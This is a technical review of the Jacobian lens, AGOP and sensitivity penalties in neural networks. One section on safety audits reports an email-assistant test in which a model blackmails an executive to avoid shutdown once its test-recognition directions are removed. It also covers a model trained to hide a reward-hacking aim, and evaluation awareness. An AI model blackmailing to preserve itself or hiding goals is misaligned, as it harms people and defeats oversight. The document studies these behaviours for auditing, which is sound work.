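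The "spider" vector might contain some of the "8" vector. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the network than the answer swaps, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

The swaps are less reliable when the model uses one concept to answer many kinds of question. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in a wider test with 16 kinds of question, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They failed most often when the original concept was weak in the lens, as number words were.

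Gurnee and colleagues also tested concept directions found without the lens. For 90 two-step prompts, they derived a direction for each unspoken concept from average activations, then split it into a part that J-lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The first part held only about 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder redirected the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates fixed. This is good evidence that the lens finds directions the model uses for such questions, though the lens doesn't find everything the model uses. After a swap of "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language of a Spanish passage but continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

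### Safety audits and the lens's limits

Auditors want to know what a model has computed but not written. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The lens showed "leverage" as the model read about the affair, but it also showed "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for a list of words related to testing and fakery. After that, the model stated that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

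Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts part of this result in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a commentary Anthropic invited. Removing the directions makes the model less likely to write words such as "fake", and what it writes influences what it does next. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of silently recognizing a test from the effect of writing that it is one. He still expects some real effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

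The lens also helped researchers study a model that others had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models (the systems that score responses during training) and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even to questions like "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a comparison model, or when the researchers applied the logit lens to the trained model at the same positions.

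An auditor who doesn't already know the aim has to choose which words to look for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) measured how well the lens predicts when a test model will produce a marker of evaluation awareness. It used AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Anthropic's readout had a median AUC of 0.531 across four benchmarks, while a score based on an extended word list reached 0.717.

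The lens has other limits that its inventors acknowledge. Each direction stands for a single token, so the lens can miss concepts that take several tokens. In the first third of the layers, the words it returns are mostly noise, and the experiments can't show whether the lens fails there or those layers hold nothing it could read. A model might also carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without using these directions, just as it continues a Spanish passage without them. Barez and colleagues also list the restriction to single tokens and to certain layers as open problems. Because of these limits, a readout that shows nothing harmful is weak evidence that a model is safe.

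### Which effects survive the average

The average of many matrices may not resemble the individual matrices. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that the averaged Jacobian had markedly different singular values from the individual Jacobians in four open language models. They then worked out which directions the averaging favours.

Let $K(c,\tau)$ be the Jacobian from the chosen layer to the final layer $\tau$ tokens later, in context $c$. For a unit direction $v$, they define

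$$a = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|Kv\|,\qquad \rho_\tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\|\mathbb{E}_\tau Kv\|}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|Kv\|},\qquad \rho_c = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}Kv\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\|\mathbb{E}_\tau Kv\|}.$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is close to 1 if the effect stays the same across later tokens, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ is close to 1 if it stays the same across contexts. Multiplying the three cancels the intermediate terms and leaves

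$$\|J_\ell v\| = a\,\rho_\tau\,\rho_c.$$

Suppose a direction moves an output by 6 and 2 at the next two tokens in one context, and by 2 and $-6$ in another. Its magnitude is 4. The averages within the two contexts are 4 and $-2$, with a mean size of 3, so the lag coherence is 3/4. The overall average is 1, so the context coherence is 1/3. Its strength in the lens is therefore $4\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac13 = 1$. It would rank below a direction that always moves the output by 1.5, even though its magnitude of 4 is more than twice as large.

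A document's topic has fairly steady effects on later words, while a word's part of speech matters briefly. This may explain why the lens showed "orange" and "lemon" when Anthropic's researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens can also pick out influential directions along which the activations vary little, because none of the three factors depends on the variance along $v$.

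The product formula is an identity, so no experiment could refute it. But a direction could score high on the product while scoring low on one factor, so Ostrow and colleagues measured each factor separately on held-out text. In all four models, each factor declined steadily from the leading J-lens direction downwards, and J-lens directions were more coherent than random ones. The directions of greatest variance were much less ordered, though in Qwen3-14B their magnitudes matched those of the J-lens after the fifth direction.

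They controlled the factors directly in a toy task, training small transformers on sequences generated by three hidden states and varying, for example, how long each state persisted. When persistence varied, the lens ranked the states in the predicted order in every training run. When the states' lag coherence varied, the ranking matched the prediction in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. The lens was noisier when context coherence varied, and some of its directions followed other variables in the task.

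The toy results support the theory more directly than the language-model results, which come from one layer of each model and a lens fitted to one dataset. The analysis also concerns the singular directions of $J_\ell$, whereas the word-indexed vectors in Anthropic's experiments are weighted mixtures of them.

### The average Jacobian as a regression

Another account treats $J_\ell$ as an approximate regression. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, ask which linear map best predicts the average future final state $y$ from an activation $h$. The least-squares answer is

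$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

Stein's lemma says that if $h$ is normally distributed and $y = f(h)$, then $W^*$ equals the average Jacobian of $f$. In one dimension the proof takes one line. A standard normal density satisfies $p'(h) = -h\,p(h)$, so integrating by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = -\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh = \mathbb{E}[h f(h)],$$

which is the regression slope when the variance is 1. For $f(h) = h^3$, both sides equal 3.

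The equality can fail badly for other distributions. If $h$ is $-1$ or 1 with equal probability, the derivative of $h^3$ is 3 at both values, but the line through the two points has slope 1. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from normal, because a few entries are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues accept that this creates an error. They measured this error and the error from curvature in Qwen3-8B, and found that both shrink towards the final layer. Large errors at early layers could help explain why the lens is unreadable there.

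A second problem with the regression account is that a final state depends on the activations at many positions. The Jacobian describes the effect of changing one activation while the others are held fixed, whereas a regression on that activation also picks up the effects of anything correlated with it. Nanda's review uses a similar contrast to explain why the J-lens works better than the tuned lens, which trains a linear map at each layer to match the model's output. A regression on an activation about basketball includes everything that later layers will work out about basketball, because the activation predicts it, but a tiny change to the activation doesn't trigger that computation.

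Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer and miss the intermediate concept. If the regression account were accurate in the middle layers, we would expect the tuned lens and the J-lens to agree more. The comparison is imperfect, because the tuned lens predicts only the next token. Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to one position do only slightly better than the logit lens, so including later tokens accounts for much of its advantage. The product formula seems the safer account, because it requires no assumptions about how activations are distributed.

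The work on regression also led Yan and colleagues to keep only the position pairs with the largest Jacobians. They found that a small share of pairs have most of the large Jacobians. These are often pairs of nearby tokens or pairs that include one especially influential token. Keeping the top 20% of pairs raised the average score for showing intermediate concepts from 18.7 to 22.1 over six tasks. Keeping only 1% lowered it to 16.5, so the smaller Jacobians aren't all noise.

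### Replications and a critique

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced an open implementation, which made outside tests easy. Nanda's team reproduced some of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, but in some of the prompts Nanda examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. He considers the lens a useful approximation that will miss some concepts and show some that aren't there, and he expects these errors to matter more for interventions than for reading.

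*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a worse result for the J-lens on two small, old models. The logit lens recovered the next token better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It also predicted later tokens better. But the J-lenses were fitted on only 30 to 150 sequences, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. Leaving out the first 32 positions when fitting improved the J-lens's typical rank for the correct token at early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. The experiment gives reason to doubt the J-lens on small models, but it didn't test whether the lens can recover unspoken intermediate concepts.

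A theoretical critique, *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026), applies to models of any size. It proves that the lens's readout depends partly on how a network would respond to activations that real text never produces, so the network's behaviour on real text doesn't determine the readout.

### Squaring before averaging

An average derivative can be 0 even when the output depends on the input. For example, $f(x) = |x|$ has slope $-1$ for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. If the inputs are spread symmetrically around zero, the average derivative and the regression slope are both 0, and a lens built from either would miss the effect of $x$. The same cancellation would hide a feature that makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half.

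The average gradient outer product (AGOP) avoids this cancellation by squaring first:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big].$$

For a unit direction $v$, the quantity $v^\top G v = \mathbb{E}\|J(x)v\|^2$ is the mean squared effect of a small step along $v$. This effect is largest along the top eigenvector of $G$. For the function $|x|$, the AGOP $G$ is 1.

For the toy network $f(x) = A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ from the first section, with inputs equally common in its four regions,

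$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 12.5 & 5\\ 5 & 12.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 17.5 and 7.5, and its top eigenvector is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the diagonal that $A$ stretches most. The matrix has a row and a column for each input coordinate and none for the outputs. It can therefore rank directions by their influence, but finding which words a direction makes more likely requires the Jacobian itself, averaged or not.

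### Trained weights, steering and superposition

Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that trained weights come to match the AGOP. Take a network $f(x) = g(Wx)$, where $W$ is the first weight matrix and $g$ is everything after it. By the chain rule,

$$G = W^\top\,\mathbb{E}\big[J_g^\top J_g\big]\,W.$$

Any direction that $W$ ignores therefore has no influence in $G$ either. The neural feature ansatz is the stronger proposal that $W^\top W$ is roughly proportional to $G$ after training. If so, the layer stretches inputs most along the directions to which the output is most sensitive, and we can find those directions from the weights alone. This proportionality isn't mathematically guaranteed, because later layers could ignore a direction that $W$ amplifies. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, note that the relation depends on the architecture,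 the initial weights and the training.

Daniel Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the AGOP to steer and monitor language models. They collect activations from prompts that do and don't express a concept, train a predictor to tell them apart, and take the top eigenvector of the predictor's AGOP as the concept's direction. Adding this direction to a language model's activations pushes the model's output towards the concept, and they monitor for the concept by measuring activations along the direction. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so the labels are needed to choose between $v$ and $-v$. The AGOP measures the predictor's sensitivity, not the language model's, so only the steering experiment tests whether the language model responds to the direction.

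Sun and colleagues use the AGOP's Frobenius norm, $F = \|G\|_F$, as a measure of superposition. In a toy model of superposition, interference between features appears as off-diagonal entries of $G$, which increase $F$. But $F$ also depends on how strongly the network responds overall, and it can't distinguish overlap from a response concentrated on one input. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

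have the same trace and the same $F$, because one is a rotation of the other. The first describes two inputs with fully overlapping effects, and the second describes one influential input and one that does nothing.

They trained small language models in 152 combinations of depth and width, at 12 sizes from 0.3 to 50 million parameters. Among models of the same size, the correlation between $F$ and test loss was at least 0.95 from 10 million parameters upwards, but slightly negative at 1 and 1.6 million. In the toy model, $F$ and the loss both peaked at 500 training examples. With 40,000 examples, a predictor that always returned the training average, and so had an AGOP of zero, had a slightly lower loss than the network (0.9924 against 0.9932). A small $F$ can therefore mean that a network has learned almost nothing from its input. $F$ tracked prediction error well in these experiments, but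 it doesn't measure the number of features.

### From average to worst-case sensitivity

The average Jacobian, the AGOP and the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the same function always fall in a fixed order. For any unit direction $v$,

$$\|\mathbb{E}[J]\,v\| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\|Jv\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|Jv\|^2} = \sqrt{v^\top G v} \;\le\; L.$$

The first step holds because averaging vectors can cancel parts of them but never add length. The second holds because a mean never exceeds a root mean square, and the last because no Jacobian stretches a vector by more than $L$. Taking the largest value over all directions gives

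$$\|\mathbb{E}[J]\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(G)} \;\le\; L,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(G)$ is the AGOP's top eigenvalue. In the J-lens setting, $\mathbb{E}\|Jv\|$ is the magnitude $a$ in the product formula, and the two coherences measure how much the averaging cancels.

| Function, with inputs symmetric around zero | Norm of average Jacobian | Root of AGOP's top eigenvalue | Lipschitz constant |
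|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert x\rvert$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| $A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, four regions equally common | 3.35 | 4.18 | 6.71 |

(The toy network's average spectral norm also rounds to 4.18, but that is a coincidence.)

The inequality holds for any collection of inputs, including a finite sample, so a J-lens fitted on a thousand prompts gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of the map from its layer to the final one. Any proposed constant below that bound is too small.

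The averages can't give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Consider a function of one variable that has slope 100 on one input in a million and slope 0 on the rest. Its average derivative is 0.0001 and the root of its AGOP is 0.1, but its Lipschitz constant is 100.

Jacobian regularisation, which is used in robustness research, penalises the AGOP's trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) during training. The trace equals $\mathbb{E}\|J\|_F^2$, the mean squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. It is never smaller than the top eigenvalue, so a low penalty also limits the average Jacobian. A low penalty doesn't limit $L$, however, since the trace is only 0.01 in the example with the rare steep input.

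A smaller Jacobian needn't change what the J-lens shows. If training halved every entry of $J_\ell$ and left the unembedding alone, the final normalisation would cancel the change, and the lens would give the same words for the same activation. A penalty can change the readout only if it shrinks some directions more than others.

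## How do spectral-norm and Jacobian penalties change a network and its gradients?

Of the two standard sensitivity penalties, spectral-norm regularisation targets only the direction each weight matrix stretches most, by penalising the matrix's largest singular value, while Jacobian regularisation penalises all the singular values of the whole network's Jacobian at the training inputs. Both are soft penalties, so neither guarantees a particular Lipschitz constant.

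### The spectral-norm penalty

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, wanted to improve accuracy on new data. They suspected that networks which react strongly to small input changes also do worse on images outside the training set. Their method minimises

$$\text{loss} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_\ell \sigma(W_\ell)^2,$$

where $\sigma(W_\ell)$ is the spectral norm of layer $\ell$'s weight matrix and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

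Let $v$ be the unit direction that $W$ stretches most, and $u$ the unit direction of the result, so that $Wv = \sigma u$. The gradient of $\sigma^2/2$ with respect to $W$ is $\sigma u v^\top$, so a gradient step on the penalty lowers the largest singular value and leaves the others unchanged. Weight decay, the more common penalty, uses the squared Frobenius norm and shrinks every singular value in the same proportion. For example, if a matrix has singular values 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0, a step that reduces the largest by a tenth gives 3.6, 1, 1, 0 and 0 under the spectral penalty, but 3.6, 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0 under weight decay. Yoshida and Miyato argue that weight decay can lose information about the input, because each layer shrinks the input in every direction.

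They find $u$ and $v$ by power iteration, which can underestimate the spectral norm. An underestimate can make a certificate false, but here it only weakens the penalty slightly. The weights change little between training steps, so each step can start from the previous estimate of $v$, and one iteration per step was enough in their experiments.

For convolutions, they rearrange the grid of weights into a matrix and penalise that matrix's norm, which can differ from the convolution's norm. For example, a convolution that adds each value in a sequence to its neighbour has weights $(1, 1)$. As a one-row matrix, these weights have norm $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, but the convolution doubles a constant sequence, so its norm is 2.

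### The Jacobian penalty

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, penalise the network's overall sensitivity. They add $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|J(x)\|_F^2$, averaged over each training batch, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the class scores with respect to the input. Computing this norm exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes for ImageNet. They estimate it from random projections instead. If $v$ is a random unit vector with one entry for each of the $C$ classes, then the average of $vv^\top$ is the identity matrix divided by $C$, and so

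$$\|J\|_F^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}_v\,\|v^\top J\|^2.$$

One backward pass gives $v^\top J$. For the matrix $A$ from the first section, a single projection gives an estimate between 10 and 90, depending on $v$, and the average over all $v$ is the correct value, 50. The errors partly cancel within a batch, and with 100 images per batch, one projection gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as much computation as usual for a small digit classifier and about twice as much for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

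On the MNIST digits, the penalty greatly reduced the Jacobian norm without reducing accuracy. (Dropout, one of the alternatives in the table, switches off random units during training.)

| Regulariser | Test accuracy | Frobenius norm of the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 32.9 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 |

Weight decay alone achieved most of the reduction. The Jacobian penalty did more to protect predictions from random noise, and it outperformed adversarial training under two attacks. But the adversarial training used single-step perturbations of at most 0.01 per pixel, while one of the attacks could change a pixel by up to 32/255, or about 0.13. With such a weak baseline, the comparison doesn't show that a Jacobian penalty can replace adversarial training.

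The penalty also approximates training on inputs with a little random noise. Suppose the loss is the squared distance between the output and a target, and the noise $\epsilon$ has standard deviation $s$ in each input. To first order, the output moves by $J\epsilon$. This movement averages to zero, so it adds only its own mean squared length to the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\|J\epsilon\|^2 = s^2\|J\|_F^2.$$

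For the matrix $A$ and $s = 0.1$, the added loss is $0.01\times 50 = 0.5$. The result is exact for a linear network, but in a nonlinear one, noise also adds terms that depend on second derivatives.

The connection with adversarial perturbations is looser. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (Wu and Li, 2024) shows that, to first order, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ raises the cross-entropy loss by at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon\|J\|_F^2$. Lowering the Jacobian norm therefore lowers an approximate, but not certified, upper bound on how much an attack can increase the loss.

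Wu and Li also warn against confusing this penalty with one on the gradient of the loss. The loss gradient is $J^\top(p-y)$, where $p$ contains the predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class. If the network with Jacobian $A$ gives the correct second class a probability of 0.999, then $p - y = (0.001, -0.001)$ and the loss gradient has a length of only about 0.005, although the spectral norm of $A$ is still 6.71. A penalty on the loss gradient can be tiny because the network is confident, even if its scores are highly sensitive.

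### How the two norms rank the same matrices

The spectral and Frobenius norms can disagree about which of two matrices is more sensitive.

| Singular values | Spectral norm | Squared Frobenius norm | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 18 | 1.125 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 20 | 5 |

The first matrix responds mainly in one direction, and the second responds equally in five. The first has the larger spectral norm, so a spectral penalty is larger for it, while a Frobenius penalty is slightly larger for the second, which has the larger squared Frobenius norm.

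A lower worst-case sensitivity can make a Jacobian harder to summarise. The second matrix is better for certification because its worst case is half as large. But the first may be easier to explain, because a single direction accounts for 16/18, or 89%, of the average squared response to a random step. In the second, every direction accounts for a fifth, so none stands out.

The two methods also apply their norms to different matrices. For the two diagonal layers from the second section, $\mathrm{diag}(10, 0.1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.1, 10)$, a penalty on each layer would be large, while a penalty on their product, the identity matrix, would be small.

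### Measured effects on spectra and rank

Yoshida and Miyato plotted the singular values of one weight matrix from DenseNet, an image classifier, and reported that the other matrices looked similar. Without regularisation, a few singular values dominated. Weight decay and adversarial training lowered the values but still left a few much larger than the rest. The spectral penalty made the spectrum flat. Since the penalty never raises a small singular value, any that grew did so because of the classification loss.

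With training batches of 4,096 images, the spectral penalty gave the best test accuracy on all four combinations of network and dataset. VGGNet on CIFAR-10, for example, reached 88.5% with the penalty, 86.3% with weight decay and 85.8% without regularisation. With batches of 64, weight decay was slightly better for both networks trained on CIFAR-100.

They also measured the loss gradient during training. Its length on test images rose along with the gap between training and test accuracy, but on DenseNet's training images it fell while the gap grew. This suggests a possible weakness of Jacobian regularisation, which measures sensitivity only at the training inputs. Smaller spectral norms lower the layer-product bound, which is often loose but applies at every input.

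More evidence on rank comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. In *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Cherif and colleagues (2024) trained networks to control simulated robot arms on sequences of ten tasks. Networks often learn the later tasks less well. The team added the orthogonality penalty from Parseval networks, which pushes all of a matrix's singular values towards the same number. The weight matrices then kept almost their full stable rank, which otherwise fell quickly, often below 10. The units' weight vectors also stayed nearly perpendicular, and the entries of the input-output Jacobian varied less in size.

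The penalised networks learned the later tasks much better, but the higher rank may not be the reason. Networks that Chung and colleagues started with low-rank weights did not necessarily fail to learn. When they tested the parts of the penalty separately, keeping the weight vectors perpendicular helped more than keeping their lengths constant, and doing both helped most. The networks also had an unpenalised last layer and extra trainable scaling factors, which Chung and colleagues added to make up for lost flexibility. The networks therefore have no fixed Lipschitz constant, and the results are about learning.

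A layer with a flat weight spectrum passes on many input directions at similar strength, so in principle its hidden activations can keep more distinctions between inputs. Which distinctions they keep also depends on the data and the nonlinearity, which the weight spectrum does not describe. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes earlier research on Lipschitz constraints as mostly empirical work on regularisation that left the underlying principles less explored. That fits the evidence on spectra, which comes from particular networks and provides no general rule for predicting a network's spectra.

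### Layer-wise and shared-subspace penalties in 2026

Two methods from 2026 change what the Jacobian penalty measures. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, penalises each layer separately with

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \phi'(z_i)^2\,\|W_i\|^2,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $W_i$ contains the weights into unit $i$, and $\phi'(z_i)$ is the slope of the unit's activation function at its current input. The inner sum is the squared Frobenius norm of one layer's Jacobian. Unlike weight decay, it counts a unit's weights only to the extent that the unit is responding. A ReLU unit that is off adds nothing, so a network could lower the penalty by switching units off as well as by shrinking weights.

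Martnishn ran 960 experiments with small networks that had two or three hidden layers. Average accuracy was 76.70% with this penalty, 76.55% with dropout, 76.43% with spectral normalization and 76.27% without regularization. Only the penalty's advantage over no regularization was statistically significant. Martnishn suggests that the method could apply directly to frontier models because it did well with GELU, an activation function common in transformers, but results from networks this small are weak support for that. Hoffman and colleagues had also objected that earlier layer-wise penalties restrict a network more than a penalty on the whole Jacobian does. The diagonal layers above are an example, since their squared Frobenius norms add up to about 200, while the squared norm of their product is 2.

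The other method tries to make the network ignore the same input directions at nearby inputs, without penalizing the Jacobian's size. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains robots to copy human demonstrations. The network takes a list of measurements, such as object positions, and outputs an action. A robot closing a coffee machine should react if the machine moves but not if a banana on the table moves. An ordinary Jacobian penalty discourages both reactions.

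The method groups states with similar Jacobians, averages $J^\top J$ within each group, and penalises the smallest eigenvalues of the average. With the usual measure of distance between actions, this average is a local version of the AGOP. Suppose there are two inputs and one output. If the Jacobian is $(1, 0)$ at one state and $(0, 1)$ at another, the output is insensitive to one input at each state, but the average is $\mathrm{diag}(0.5, 0.5)$ and its smallest eigenvalue is 0.5. If the Jacobian is $(1, 0)$ at both, the average is $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$ and its smallest eigenvalue is 0. It would still be 0 if both Jacobians were ten times larger, so this penalty doesn't limit the Lipschitz constant.

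Across three tasks on a real robot arm, the average success rate rose from 18% to 57% without extra data. In simulations, penalizing the Jacobian's norm often gave worse results than training without a penalty. These results measure robustness, but the method could also help with interpretation. When the robot is insensitive to the same directions in nearby states, one description of those directions holds for the whole group, whereas a Jacobian from a single state may describe only that state.

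### Early evidence that penalties make gradients more readable

To test whether penalised networks are easier to interpret, researchers have mostly looked at their saliency maps. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used image classifiers, whose gradients can be displayed as images. The gradient with respect to a word's embedding has no such visual form, so testing readability in a language model would need a different method, such as the token removal that Liu and colleagues used for Jacobian Scopes.

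Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, criticised methods such as SmoothGrad, which smooth saliency maps to make a noisy gradient look cleaner. The noise may reflect a real sensitivity, for example to background pixels, in which case smoothing hides a weakness that an attacker can use. They instead proposed training the network to have a smooth raw gradient, by penalising the squared length of the loss gradient. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun had introduced this penalty in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data.

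They tested small convolutional networks on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers, and on notMNIST, a set of letters in different fonts. For each dataset, they chose the penalty strength that best resisted attacks made for other networks while keeping accuracy on ordinary images at 97% or more of its normal level. The penalised networks resisted these transferred attacks better than undefended networks did. The penalised networks were still vulnerable to attacks made for them, and the resulting images also fooled all the other networks.

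Those images were also more meaningful. When an attack changed a 0 or a 1 until a penalised network classified it as a different digit, the result often looked like that digit. In a study of such errors, eleven people judged the penalised networks' mistakes more reasonable than those of the other networks. This suggests that the penalised networks' gradients follow features that people also use, but the evidence comes from few people and very simple images.

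The same experiments also show that small loss gradients don't guarantee robustness. Some of the comparison networks were trained by defensive distillation, which makes predictions extremely confident. Their loss gradients were so close to zero that an attack using those gradients often left the image unchanged, so the networks looked robust. But images made to attack other networks fooled them easily.

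### Saliency maps from 1-Lipschitz networks

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, studied networks with a hard constraint and an unusual loss. For two classes, the network $f$ gives a single score, and its sign is the prediction. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{-}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{+}[f(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; m - y f(x))\big],$$

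where the first two averages are over the negative and positive classes, $y$ is 1 or $-1$, and $m$ is a margin. The first two terms push the classes' average scores apart. Because $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, it can only separate them as far as the distance between the images allows. This makes the task equivalent to an optimal transport problem, which asks how to move one class's images onto the other's with the least total movement. The last term penalises scores that are wrong or too close to zero.

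Suppose, for example, that the positive class is the point $(0,0)$ and the negative class is the point $(3,4)$, at a distance of 5. With a small margin, one optimal score is $f(x) = 2.5 - 0.6x_1 - 0.8x_2$. At $(0,0)$ the score is 2.5 and the gradient is $(-0.6, -0.8)$, so the score falls fastest towards $(3,4)$. Moving 2.5 in that direction reaches the decision boundary at $(1.5, 2)$. The score therefore equals the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the direction of attack points to a real member of the other class.

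Serrurier and colleagues prove that the optimal solution has both properties more generally, although the result about the boundary assumes that the classes don't overlap. They argue that an adversarial perturbation of such a network also explains its decision, since it shows what would have to change in the input. For example, following the gradient of a trained digit classifier turned a 0 into a 5. The changes were less clear on ImageNet, perhaps because it is hard to define a transport plan between every pair of 1,000 classes.

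They then compared saliency maps from these networks and from ordinary ones. Fidelity is the correlation between the importance the map assigns to a set of pixels and the drop in the network's score when noise replaces them. Instability measures how differently the map ranks pixels in nearby images, so lower is better. The CelebA network detects moustaches in photographs of faces.

| Dataset | Fidelity, 1-Lipschitz | Fidelity, ordinary | Instability, 1-Lipschitz | Instability, ordinary |
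|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| CelebA | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The 1-Lipschitz networks scored better on every dataset, but the gain in fidelity for cats and dogs was slight, and a correlation of 0.24 is still weak. The Lipschitz constraint may not be the main cause of the improvement. It limits the length of the gradient, but a gradient predicts the effect of a large change only if it stays the same over that distance. The loss may help with this, because in the pure transport problem the score falls at a constant rate between each image and its partner. The 1-Lipschitz networks also had a different activation function and no batch normalisation, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

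Serrurier and colleagues also report that the 1-Lipschitz networks' plain saliency maps nearly match their SmoothGrad maps, which would make smoothing unnecessary. On CelebA, the distance between the two maps was 0.0003, compared with 0.14 for the ordinary network. On ImageNet, the distance was only 14% smaller than for the ordinary network, so the evidence there is weak.

People had marked the important parts of about 200,000 ImageNet images, and the 1-Lipschitz networks' saliency maps agreed with these marks better than the maps of more than 100 other networks did, including one trained specifically to agree with them. But the 1-Lipschitz version of a 50-layer network was less accurate, reaching 67% on ImageNet compared with 75% for the ordinary version. Doubling its size raised this to 70%. The 1-Lipschitz networks also took three to six times as long to train.

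### Why a penalty that treats all directions alike can clean up a gradient

A Jacobian penalty doesn't distinguish meaningful input directions from meaningless ones, yet it removes noise from the gradient and keeps the picture. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. Realistic images fill only a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. The network needs some sensitivity along this surface to tell the classes apart, so flattening it there raises the classification loss. The penalty can reduce sensitivity off the surface without raising that loss.

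Suppose a linear classifier takes two pixels as input, and the second pixel is black (value 0) in every training image. The weights $(1, 7)$ and $(1, 0)$ give identical predictions on this data, but the gradient for $(1, 7)$ makes the second pixel look most important. A penalty on the gradient's length selects $(1, 0)$. The saliency map is then correct, and an attacker can't fool the classifier by changing the second pixel.

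Srinivas and colleagues prove a general link between the two benefits. To first order, noise $u$ changes the output by $\nabla f\cdot u$, so the average squared change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. If the noise is only off the surface, it is proportional to the squared length of the gradient's off-surface part. The off-surface fraction of a network's sensitivity to small noise therefore equals the off-surface fraction of its squared gradient length. For example, if the gradient is $(3, 1)$, with the first coordinate along the surface and the second off it, this fraction is $1/10$.

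They tested the account on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robust training, one of which was a gradient penalty. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate which directions lie along the surface. As the penalty grew, the networks passed through three stages:

- With a weak penalty, they were accurate but more sensitive off the surface than along it, and their gradients looked like noise.
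- With a moderate penalty, off-surface sensitivity fell while sensitivity along the surface stayed about the same. Accuracy remained high, and the gradients looked most like real image structure.
- With a very strong penalty, sensitivity along the surface fell as well. Accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less recognisable.

A stronger penalty is therefore not always better for readability. However, Srinivas and colleagues measured readability automatically, by how visually similar each gradient was to the direction in which a diffusion model (an image generator) would change the image to make it more typical of its class. They used that direction as a stand-in for the gradient of the best possible classifier, which nobody can compute. They also do not fully prove that robust training must lead to low off-surface sensitivity.

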